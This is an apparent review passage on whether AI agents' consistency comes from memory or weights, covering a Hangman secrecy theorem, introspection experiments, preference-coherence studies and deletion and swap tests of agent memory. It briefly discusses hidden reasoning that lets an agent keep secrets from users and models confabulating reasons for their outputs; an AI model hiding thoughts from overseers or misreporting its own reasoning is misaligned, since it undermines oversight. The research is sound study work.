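In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) turn the argument from identical transcripts into a theorem. It covers tasks in which an agent must pick a secret and then answer according to it, as the host does in Hangman. If the agent bases each reply only on the conversation that the user can also see, it cannot guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Secrecy means that the conversation does not reveal the secret before the rules require it to, and consistency means that every reply fits one fixed secret.

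The proof compares two games in which the host has shown only six blanks. The secret is "galaxy" in one and "jungle" in the other. If the player asks whether there is an A, a consistent host must say yes in the first game and no in the second. But the agent's reply depends only on the visible conversation, which is the same in both games, so its probability of saying yes must also be the same. It cannot be both 100% and 0%. Random replies do not help, since the agent would draw them from the same probabilities in both games.

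The proof assumes that the agent could have chosen more than one secret. An agent whose weights made it choose "planet" in every game could answer every question about "planet" correctly from the visible conversation alone. The theorem therefore rules out only choices that could have been different, which are the choices the DONE game fails to produce.

Baldelli and colleagues built a test for such choices. After four turns of Hangman, their software copies the conversation several times. In one copy, it asks the model to reveal the secret word. In the others, it asks whether the secret word is a particular candidate. There are five candidates, all of which fit the board, and one is the revealed word. The model passes if it answers yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. They ran the same test on a game in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness and a medical student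 asks about symptoms.

The experiments covered four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and two from the Qwen3 series, with 50 games for each combination of model, task and memory design. The table gives the range of pass rates across the four models.

| Memory design | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
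| All private reasoning kept between turns | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, model decides when to update them | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes, software updates them every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

(For the two rows on private notes, the figures are for the design that rewrites the whole note each time.)

The existing memory systems did little better than no memory on Hangman, even though they store text and load it into the context. They save what people and the model say in the conversation, and the secret word was never said. One system recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter "h". The private notes, by contrast, contained a line giving the secret word, and the software included that line in the model's context at every turn.

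Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the secret-illness games even when the software updated the notes every turn, and it often failed by revealing the secret. A private place to write is therefore not enough for every model, but it was the only change in these experiments that made most of the models consistent on both tasks.

### Reasoning that the software keeps or drops

Many recent models write out reasoning before they reply, and the user may see only a summary of it or nothing at all. A model could choose a word in this reasoning, but in the usual chat set-up the software drops the reasoning before the next turn.

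Baldelli and colleagues observed this in November 2025 when they asked Google's Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen GALAXY, and it put up six blanks. When the user asked whether there was an A, the next summary gave the secret word as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. In this case the model had made a choice in its first turn, but the software deleted the only text that recorded it, and the model made another.

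When the software keeps the private reasoning, consistency on Hangman rises to between 82% and 98%, as the table shows, but this adds about ten times as much text to the context as the short notes do. Whether the user can see the record makes no difference to consistency. A choice made in hidden reasoning lasts only if later turns include that reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues point out a drawback for oversight, since a private workspace that helps an agent keep a secret from the user can also hold thoughts that nobody examines.

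The same holds for a coding agent that privately picks a launch date while the team makes its own estimates. If the agent's software keeps neither the reasoning nor a note, there is no date to compare with the team's estimates, and the agent will produce one when asked.

### Evidence that earlier states affect later reports

Some experiments do find a model drawing on its earlier internal state when it reports on itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied Claude models at Anthropic, which develops them. In one experiment, the model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind. The researcher replaces its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asks whether the model meant to say that, and the model usually says it was an accident.

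Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added the pattern of activity that goes with the word "bread" to the model's internal state while it was processing the original sentence. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as its own word. Adding the pattern for some other word had less effect, and adding the "bread" pattern after the forced reply did not produce the same result, so the model must have been using its state from before the reply. Lindsey suggests that it compares the word in the text with what it had been about to say. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many of the other Claude models showed it to some degree.

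This is good evidence that models can check an output against something that came before it, and it does not conflict with the argument from identical transcripts. What a model is "about to say" is a set of probabilities over possible words, and in ordinary use the text determines them, so they are the same in every run with that text. Lindsey's intervention made two runs with identical text differ internally, which does not happen in ordinary use. The model had also not chosen the word it accepted, and it invented a reason for having thought of it, much as Shkolnikov's models did.

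Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and that the set-up is artificial. In a related experiment, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an added concept only about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that other researchers reproduced that experiment in open models and examined a rival explanation, that the text merely looks unusual to a model whose state has been altered.

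*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracks a model's probabilities over the possible answers while it writes its reasoning. It defines commitment as the first point at which the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and keeps that lead until the answer appears. A model can therefore settle on an answer before stating it, but by then it has already written text that differs from one run to the next.

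*Hidden Commitment* (2026) gives models two documents that support different answers and tries to predict from each model's internal state which document it will use. As the model forms its answer, the prediction is nearly perfect in a Qwen model and almost as good in a Gemma model. At the end of the prompt, before the Qwen model has written anything, the prediction is much less accurate.

### Particular choices and general leanings

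The evidence is fairly clear that when a choice could have gone either way, it lasts only if text recording it reaches the model later, whether in the conversation, a note or preserved reasoning. When a long-running agent sticks with one of two equally good plans for a month, it does so because of its records. Shkolnikov goes further and attributes persistence to the surrounding software if it ends when that software is removed, which raises the question of where a goal has to be stored.

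A tendency in the weights is different because it is the same in every run and needs no record. Baldelli and colleagues found such tendencies in the secrets their models revealed. For its Hangman word, GPT-OSS 120B most often named "planet", while the smaller GPT-OSS model tended to name "python". Asked for a secret illness, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B both tended to name sarcoidosis. Baldelli and colleagues add that at temperature zero, with a fixed prompt, a model would always arrive at the same secret. It would then seem to remember its choice from one game to the next.

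The failures at guessing games are therefore weak evidence about whether models have stable goals. Luo, Xu and colleagues call the secret target a goal, but nothing in the game favours one number in the list over another. A model with a stable goal, such as careful releases, would not need to choose it afresh in each session. If the coding assistant would have recommended slow releases in 95 of 100 fresh sessions, it already had the leaning it expressed in January. If it would have split evenly, the remark was much like Shkolnikov's sampled option, and became a position because the note recorded it.

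## How consistent are a model's preferences when it remembers nothing?

A model's general preferences, unlike a secret choice, can last from one session to the next without a record. Researchers measure these preferences by asking a model the same question in many separate sessions with no shared memory. Any consistency they find comes from the model's weights, so it is the baseline for judging what memory adds.

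Chance alone produces some agreement between sessions. Suppose the coding assistant recommends slow releases with probability p in any fresh session, and fast releases otherwise. It makes the same recommendation in two such sessions with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is about 90% when p is 0.95, 58% when p is 0.7, and still 50% when p is 0.5 and the assistant has no preference.

People often treat at least four properties as one when they call a preference consistent. Repeatability means giving the same answer to an identical question in separate sessions. Transitivity relates answers to different questions, so an assistant that prefers two weeks of tests to one, and one week to none, should prefer two weeks to none. Stability across contexts means that the preference holds when the surrounding task changes, so that the assistant favours slow releases both when it drafts a blog post and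 when it plans a launch. The fourth property is whether the preference affects how hard the assistant works, for example whether it writes better tests when an outcome it prefers depends on them. Only the last two come close to a stable goal, but most of the evidence concerns the first two.

### Turning choices into a scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that models have coherent preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 23 models. In each question, they showed a model two outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B.

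The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the software picks roughly 9,000 that look most informative. The researchers ask the model about each of these pairs 20 times, ten with the outcomes in one order and ten in the other. They then look for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would account for the answers.

Their method follows a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average. For an outcome x, the average is μ(x) and the variance, which measures the spread, is σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is

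P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. To take an example with invented numbers, let x be "the payment page launches after two weeks of tests", with an average utility of 0.9, and let y be "the payment page launches on Friday", with 0.3. If both variances are 0.5, the square root is 1, and the probability is Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If both variances were 0.18, the square root would be 0.6 and the probability Φ(1), or about 84%. So the size of the gap matters, and so does how noisy the two utilities are.

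Fitting utilities to answers already collected proves little, so the test is whether they predict answers on pairs left out of the fit. In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities did this 92.0% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered A or B at random. Across the models, the accuracy of the fit rose with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of knowledge, with a correlation of about 0.76. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

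The same data show how often each model repeated its choice. Averaged over all the pairs, GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time. The random model scored 58.7%, which is above half because one option usually leads by luck in 20 tries.

Averaging over the two orders hides some of the inconsistency, though. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A whichever option came first. It took the money when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they cut it to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and their fits improve when they count such cases as an even split. That seems reasonable for the $3,000 case. But a user normally asks only once, so on a near-tie the order of the options would decide what the model recommends.

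### Where the ranking breaks

If a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, its choices form a cycle and no ranking can represent them. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues put the rate below 1% for the largest models. (The conference version gives GPT-4o a log probability of −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base 10.) *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also found that cycles become rarer as models become more capable. It tested 20 models from ten developers, used new material and required each model to carry out the task it chose.

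Philosophers have objected that it is easy to fit utilities to a model's choices, and that coherent values should also extend to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned this objection into an experiment in *Incoherent Values?*. They had a language model write six variants of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, three that weaken what makes the outcome worth choosing and three that strengthen it. Together with the original, the variants form a ladder of seven rungs. For the payment page, the rungs might run from a launch with no testing to one in which testers have tried every kind of payment. Another model then checked that the rungs were in the right order, and only 100 ladders passed the checks.

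Each rung competed against the same 30 comparison statements, with 20 trials for each pairing. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of trials in which the model chose each rung over a given statement, a coherent model should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

because a better version of an outcome should never do worse against the same rival. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 of these curves. The table shows the share that never dipped, for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with and without written reasoning before the answer.

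| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence that coherence does not simply emerge with scale. They compared only three closely related models, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found their trend across models ranging from half a billion weights to the largest models of 2024. Both findings could therefore be right.

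The measure is also strict. A curve that otherwise climbs steadily from 0.10 to 0.90 fails if it slips from 0.50 to 0.48 at one rung. A flat curve passes, however, so a model that always chose the comparison statement would score perfectly on that pairing. A score of 41.3% means that small improvements to an outcome often did not make the model more likely to choose it, or made it less likely, not that the model got most of its choices wrong. The model can still have a low rate of cycles, because three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid strike will usually be far apart in value, while neighbouring rungs are close together.

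Another kind of incoherence appears when models express preferences as numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. Sometimes they asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. At other times they showed the model two priced offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

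The two kinds of answer must be consistent with each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model says the traveller would pay at most $400 for flight X and $520 for flight Y, and that the listed prices are $300 and $350. Flight X is then $100 below the traveller's maximum and flight Y is $170 below, so the price of Y could rise by $70 before the traveller had no preference between them. If the model's average answer is $20 when asked directly how much the price of Y could rise, no single set of values can produce both answers.

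In all three domains, Ford and colleagues found large discrepancies of this sort, especially between the two kinds of question. Averaging over more sessions removes random variation but not these discrepancies. A model can therefore be highly repeatable but incoherent, answering each question consistently while its answers to different questions contradict one another. Its preferences can also be transitive but incoherent. If a model values A above B by $10, B above C by $10 and A above C by $50, the order is consistent but the amounts do not add up.

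These judgments are about a described person, so they are weaker evidence of what the model itself would choose. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whichever item they buy, which is standard in economics but could fail for someone on a tight budget. Even so, Mazeika and colleagues intend their fitted utilities to measure how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another, as well as which one it prefers. They use them to calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. An exchange rate like that requires the amounts to be consistent with each other, which a low rate of cycles does not guarantee.

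### The same choice inside a different task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed the capitalisation and punctuation, added typing errors and relabelled the options. They also placed the questions after long logs of unrelated software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini barely changed under any of these variations, so adding a lot of unrelated text to the context does not by itself disturb the ranking.

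Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task the model was doing when it had to choose. They asked the same questions on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the answers. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The five models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

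In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two were matters of fact (which is more democratic, and which has the higher life expectancy). For every model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts by more than chance would explain. They did in 37% of the 300 cases. The rate was 40% for matters of taste and still 31% for matters of fact. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned more toward countries of the Global South when writing a video blog script and more toward the Global North when answering the bare question.

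The other experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. The broad order across categories stayed the same, but rankings within a category changed substantially, and exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of 10 to 1 in one context would typically become about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1 in another. Rewording the question or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

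Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, with differences in 33 of its 60 cases, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. If that pattern holds for more models, the more capable ones are more coherent within a context but less stable between contexts. Part of the gap may come from the test, since differences between contexts are harder to detect statistically when a model's choices are noisy in every context.

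A model whose choices shift between contexts may still have consistent preferences. It may be choosing what suits the task, as someone ghostwriting a video blog picks what suits the video. Even so, a stable goal has to hold across situations, and a ranking measured with questions asked on their own does not reliably predict what a model will choose halfway through a piece of writing. On present evidence, models' preferences are stable when the options differ greatly in value and unstable when they are close, and the instability grows when the surrounding task is relevant to the choice.

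### Whether a preferred outcome changes the work

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities guide behaviour outside the A/B format by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. However, a model gives up nothing by naming a painting, and a goal ought to affect how it does tasks as well as how it answers questions.

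Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models from six developers. They first fitted utilities for each model in each of four domains: lives saved in different religions, lives saved in different countries, animals saved from dying, and government policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 fits was 0.889. By the standards of *Utility Engineering*, these models had highly coherent preferences.

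The researchers then asked each model to write an essay, a summary for a grant application, a report on a technical incident or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries by majority vote without seeing the promises.

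If the preferences motivated the models, the entries written for a preferred outcome should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. When the researchers instead simply urged the models to do well, those entries won 76.8% of the time, and the advantage was reliable in 25 combinations. Entries written after the model was told it was "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", won 61.2% of the time. The judges could therefore detect better work, and the models could produce it.

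Zhou and Ackerman rule out several other explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger effects, and the models did no better work when promised that 1,000 lives would be saved than in a competition with no stated prize. Giving the models room to reason made no difference on the essay task. The models could also have done better, because entries written with the exhortation easily beat those written with the ordinary prompt, while entries written for a preferred outcome did no better than the ordinary ones.

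These results are strong evidence against treating a fitted utility as a desire, but weaker evidence that models lack motivating preferences of any kind. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the topic, so a model could have preferences and still work equally well for every sponsor, just as a conscientious translator does equally careful work for a charity she admires and one she finds dull. The model may also have judged the promise probably false, since no sponsor existed. The promised outcome did affect the work when it was harmful, of a kind that developers probably train models to avoid. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals.

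Wang and colleagues examined a different kind of influence, on the work a model chooses to do. In one of their three experiments, each model chose between two questions and then had to answer the one it picked. Most of the questions came from Quora, a question-and-answer website. Another 20 were "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by asking models to write whatever they liked and then working out what question would have prompted the result. Nearly every model preferred these to every kind of question written by humans.

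The preferences are reported as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A gap of 600 points means a model picks the higher-scored option about 97% of the time. Obscene questions scored −463. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome scored −310, so a model would pick one over a comparable question about 14% of the time.

In another experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 10 or 20 temperature conversions. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. The 20 models also had similar preferences among kinds of question, with a median rank correlation of 0.79, which suggests a common source in their training.

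Wang and colleagues call these revealed preferences, because the model faces the consequence of its choice. They did not measure how well the models did the work they chose, or vary the surrounding task as Trhlik and colleagues did. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Across these experiments, leanings in the weights affect what a model selects, recommends or declines, but there is little sign that they affect how hard it works for an outcome it ranks highly.

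### What is left for a note to add

None of these researchers gave a model a memory store, but their results indicate where one could make a difference. For example, the assistant that recommends slow releases in 95 of 100 fresh sessions gives the same recommendation in any two sessions about 90% of the time without a note. A note could therefore raise the agreement by ten percentage points at most, and emptying the store would change little. Large models are similarly consistent in most comparisons between very different outcomes and in strong aversions, such as the one to obscene questions.

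Memory can do more to make a model's choices consistent when the model values two options about equally. GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car depended on which option came first, and a stored line saying "I chose the car" could make it choose the car from then on. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, a model that could see its earlier answer was much less likely to change it. Similarly, a model that gives incompatible valuations in separate sessions could look consistent if it reads its first valuation and works out the rest from that.

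A note could have the largest effect on preferences that vary with context. Suppose that, without memory, the assistant favours fast releases when it drafts a post for a developers' forum and slow ones when someone asks it directly. If it could read a note of its answer to the direct question, it might recommend slow releases in the forum post too, and a reader would see one steady opinion even though the weights alone produce two. Which opinion spreads would depend on which task came first. The first opinion might not spread, though, because Armstrong found that an earlier answer often pushes the answer to a related question the other way.

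Depending on its wording, a note may also affect how hard the assistant works. "I prefer well-tested releases" records a ranking, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a ranking alone would not improve the assistant's tests. "It is vital that every release is well tested" resembles the exhortation they used, which did improve the work. An assistant could write either line to summarise the same conversation.

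## How much does consistency with memory say about underlying goals?

The user who got the same advice in January and March may conclude that the assistant has a stable goal of careful releases in its weights, which would remain if somebody emptied the memory store. Matching advice supports that conclusion only if it would be less likely without the goal. An assistant that reads its own note will probably repeat the advice with or without the goal, so the match is very weak evidence.

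### How far agreement should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(agreement | goal) / P(agreement | no goal)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the agreement if the system has the goal divided by its probability if the system doesn't.

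Here is an example with invented numbers. The user starts with a probability of 0.5 that the assistant has the goal, or odds of 1. An assistant with the goal would agree with its January answer 90% of the time. With a memory store, an assistant without the goal would agree 85% of the time, because it reads the note. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.51. If there were no memory store, an assistant without the goal would agree only 10% of the time. The ratio would be 9, and agreement would raise the probability to 0.90.

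Further months of agreement add less evidence when the system has memory. Even if ten sessions in a row agreed with the note and each counted as separate evidence, the probability would reach only 0.64. The sessions aren't separate, because the same note influences all of them. Without memory, two agreeing sessions would take the probability to about 0.99.

The result depends on the two figures for an assistant without the goal. The 0.85, for an assistant with memory, is plausible for a model under no pressure, since Shkolnikov's models favoured a recorded choice in about 99% of copies. It would be too high for GPT-4o facing contrary advice, because GPT-4o changed its answer almost as often when it could see that answer as when it could not. The 0.10, for an assistant without memory, suits a question with about ten possible answers. If the only answers are slow and fast, an assistant with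 no preference would agree with its earlier answer half the time, and the probability that the assistant has the goal would rise only to 0.64 even without memory.

None of this is evidence against the goal. If the user has other reasons to believe in it, such as results from stateless sessions, she should continue to do so. To learn more, she has to find a situation in which an assistant with the goal would probably behave differently from one without it. The deletion test and the swap test do this by changing the record. She can also look at cases that the record does not cover and cases where following it has serious drawbacks.

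### Emptying the store

In a deletion test, a researcher copies the assistant and its memory store, empties the store in one copy, and asks each copy the same question in, say, 100 fresh sessions. If the copy with the empty store still recommends slow releases nearly every time, the recommendation comes from the weights or the system prompt, and a second run with a neutral system prompt can show which. If the recommendation drops to chance level, the note was responsible.

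Deleting one line is better than deleting the whole store, because an assistant that has also lost its knowledge of the codebase may change its advice for that reason. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows how precise a deletion can be. Agents with memory files explored a simulated world of blocks for 30 hours, and almost all of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same. The erased notes described a skill, but the same method would work for a preference.

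The test also needs a control for the mere presence of a record. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of which news outlets AI models cite, gave six models an irrelevant memory about a houseplant and detected no change in any of its five measures. Some memories with relevant content shifted citations by 35 to 37 percentage points compared with the houseplant memory, so their content made the difference.

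A deletion test can mislead without an untouched copy for comparison. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models play 20 rounds against a scripted opponent that never cooperated, and edited or shortened the models' records at round 14. Cooperation then fell by 4.4 to 7.0 percentage points, and they concluded that the models had settled into retaliation that persisted after the evidence for it was removed. But cooperation also fell by 5.4 points when they left the records alone. The opponent also kept defecting, so the edited records immediately began to fill with new defections. In a test of the coding assistant, preventing it from writing new notes until the end would avoid this second problem.

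Agents often keep several kinds of record, and clearing one may leave the others still affecting behavior. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an agent's self-description from careful to concise and decisive. The agent then stored memories of users who wanted speed and confidence. A judge model scored the decisive style at 2.0 under the original description and 7.0 after the change. When Tallam restored the careful description but kept the memories, the score was 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0)). The experiment used five tasks and one family of models. Because the remaining memories described users who liked quick answers, the agent may partly have been trying to please them.

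### Replacing the record

In a swap test, the replacement note should have the same date, length and format as the original. If the advice changes to match the new note, it depends on the note. If the advice stays the same even though the new note is in the context, the cause is in the weights or the prompt.

Replacing a record could also disturb an agent's behaviour for technical reasons. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) controls for this in an experiment on two robot-control systems. When the researchers rebuilt each robot's own history and put it back, one system succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and the other in 47 of 48. When they inserted a history from a run with the opposite target, each system went for that target in all 48 runs.

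Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, ran a swap test on language models playing repeated games. In the Trust Game, two players running on the same model each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 20. The prompt includes up to 80 recent rounds, a 99% probability that another round will follow, and an instruction to maximise their total over the long run.

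Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games. Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 51.2% of its Trust Game moves when given two past rounds and in 9.5% when given 80. To test whether the length of the history or its content caused the drop, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest few with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table shows cooperation rates in the Trust Game.

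| Model | No history | 80 real rounds | 78 invented cooperative rounds, 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.9% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

Cooperation recovered strongly in three models and only partly in GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B. The recovery faded as the share of real rounds grew. With 40 real rounds out of 80, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation was back down to 11.6%. Since the length of the record never changed, its content must have caused the difference.

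The first two columns of results show why a deletion test is not enough. Llama 3.3 70B almost never cooperated when it had no history, and rarely did when it had a real one. A researcher who only deleted the history would see little change and might conclude that the model had a settled disposition to defect. But the model's default happened to match what the real history encouraged, and the results with an invented history show that the disposition was easy to reverse.

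The same model behaved differently in the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other. It cooperated 96.0% of the time with no history and 100% with 80 real rounds, which looks much more like a tendency in its weights. A model's behavior can therefore depend on its record in one setting and hardly at all in another.

These results do not show that the models' goals changed. The prompt told them to maximise their points, and cooperating with a partner who has cooperated for 78 rounds is a sensible way to do that. The invented record changed their information about the other player as well as about their own past. To avoid this problem with the coding assistant, a researcher should swap only the note of its opinion and keep any notes about faults or customer complaints.

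### Cases that the record does not cover

For a new-case test, the researcher chooses tasks where a goal of careful releases would make a difference but that share no wording with the note. The assistant might write a release script, divide a budget between features and testing, or choose between two contractors. The researcher runs each task with the original note, with the opposite note and with no note. People who don't know what is in the store then score the results.

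If the assistant adds the tests even with an empty store, it has the disposition without the note. If it adds them only after reading the note, it is treating the note as an aim, and that aim is in the store. If it adds them in neither case, it has been repeating an opinion. The comparison with an empty store is essential because models sometimes apply notes well beyond the cases they were written for.

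Liu and colleagues also give an example of a disposition in the weights carrying over to new cases. They trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from a game about contributing to a shared pool, then tested it on three other games with 80 rounds of visible history. Its cooperation rate rose from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma. Both players ran on the same model, though, so each soon had a history of cooperation to read. The experiment does not show how the trained model would respond to a long record of betrayal.

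### Cases where keeping to the record is costly

The researcher can also raise the cost of following the note. The user might say that delaying the payment page will cost $1,000, then $10,000, then $100,000, while the researcher records the amount at which the assistant recommends an early release. If the assistant holds out to about the same amount with an empty store, its resistance comes from the weights or the prompt. If it holds out only after reading the note, the resistance comes from the note.

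An assistant with a stable goal may still give way when it has a strong enough reason, just as a careful engineer would still release an urgent security fix on a Friday. The useful comparison is how strong the reason must be before the assistant gives way under each record.

Persisting in a behavior that lowers its reward also does not prove that a model has a goal in its weights. As Gemma 3 12B saw more history in the Trust Game, its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19, and it kept defecting even though it was instructed to earn as much as possible. A different history would have reversed this behavior, but an observer who saw only the persistence might infer a strong commitment to defecting.

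### A measure of how much is borrowed

The results of a deletion test can be turned into a single number, the borrowed share:

B = (C₁ − C₀) / C₁

C₁ is the proportion of sessions in which the agent agrees with its recorded position when it has its store, and C₀ is the same proportion when the store is empty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant recommends slow releases in 95 of 100 sessions with its store and 60 of 100 without it. Then B is (0.95 − 0.60)/0.95 ≈ 0.37, so about 37% of the agreement depended on the store.

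When there are only two possible answers, the borrowed share understates the role of memory, because an assistant with no preference would still give consistent answers half the time. Subtracting that 0.50 from the denominator gives 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78. Reports of a borrowed share should therefore include the number of possible answers.

The measure can also mislead when agreement is already high without the store. If agreement is 95% without the store and 99% with it, B is only 0.04 because the note had almost no room to add anything. The assistant did not need the note, but an opposite note might still change its advice. Llama 3.3 70B in the Trust Game is an extreme case. It defected 93.1% of the time with its real history and 99.8% with none, so B is about −0.07. Yet with the invented history it defected only 2.6% of the time.

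A borrowed share near zero can also mean that the agent never saw the note. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether assistants remember how users like to interact with them. Three memory systems that retrieve text from a store scored about 50%, no better than having no memory. They mostly retrieved events from earlier sessions, and users' stated preferences rarely reached the agent. Only memory kept in files clearly helped. A researcher should therefore check that the note was in the context before calculating B.

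An agent may also have good reason to depart from its record, such as a stored report that slow releases are driving customers away. A copy with an empty store would keep to the old advice, so B would be negative even though the agent's memory was working properly. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) separates cases in which an agent should act on a remembered preference from those in which it should not. An agent should not let a preference decide a question of fact, apply it to the wrong person or situation, put it ahead of current evidence, or follow it after it has been updated. Sessions in which an agent departs from its record for these reasons should not count as failures of consistency.

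### Few tests of an assistant's own preferences

Very few researchers have run deletion or swap tests on an assistant's own recorded opinions across sessions. Most work on memory and preferences is about what users prefer. *Always-On Agents*, for example, defines preferences as lasting statements about how the user wants the agent to behave.

Researchers could study an assistant's goals by adapting experiments on how assistants handle users' preferences. *HabitusMem* (2026) keeps the question and its four possible answers the same and changes one element of the history, such as whether a preference still stands, has been withdrawn or has been replaced. It separately checks whether the altered fact appears in the memory at all. That check would show whether an assistant ignored a note or never received it.

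The closest study of models' own preferences is probably *The Quine Test* (2026). Ten models made 110 forced choices and wrote descriptions of themselves. The researchers gave the descriptions to other models to see whether their choices would move toward those of the original model. Ordinary self-descriptions, even ones of 2,000 words, did not reliably have this effect. Descriptions worked only when they listed the original model's preferences or stated them as a policy. A fresh copy of the original model matched its choices more closely than the other models did, with or without the description.

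This is evidence that a model's weights carry many preferences that its account of itself leaves out. A note such as "I favour slow, well-tested releases" may still have an effect, because it is close to a policy, the kind of text that did transfer.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, swapped whole memories between AI agents. Fifty agents, all running on the same Qwen model but with different assigned personas, wrote their own notes while exchanging messages on simulated social media. The researchers then added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. Giving one agent's memories to another moved the recipient's scores about 60% of the way toward the donor's on a set of personality measures. Swapping the persona prompts had almost as large an effect. When an agent was restarted in a live simulation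 with another agent's memory and conversation history, it behaved like that agent from its next turn.
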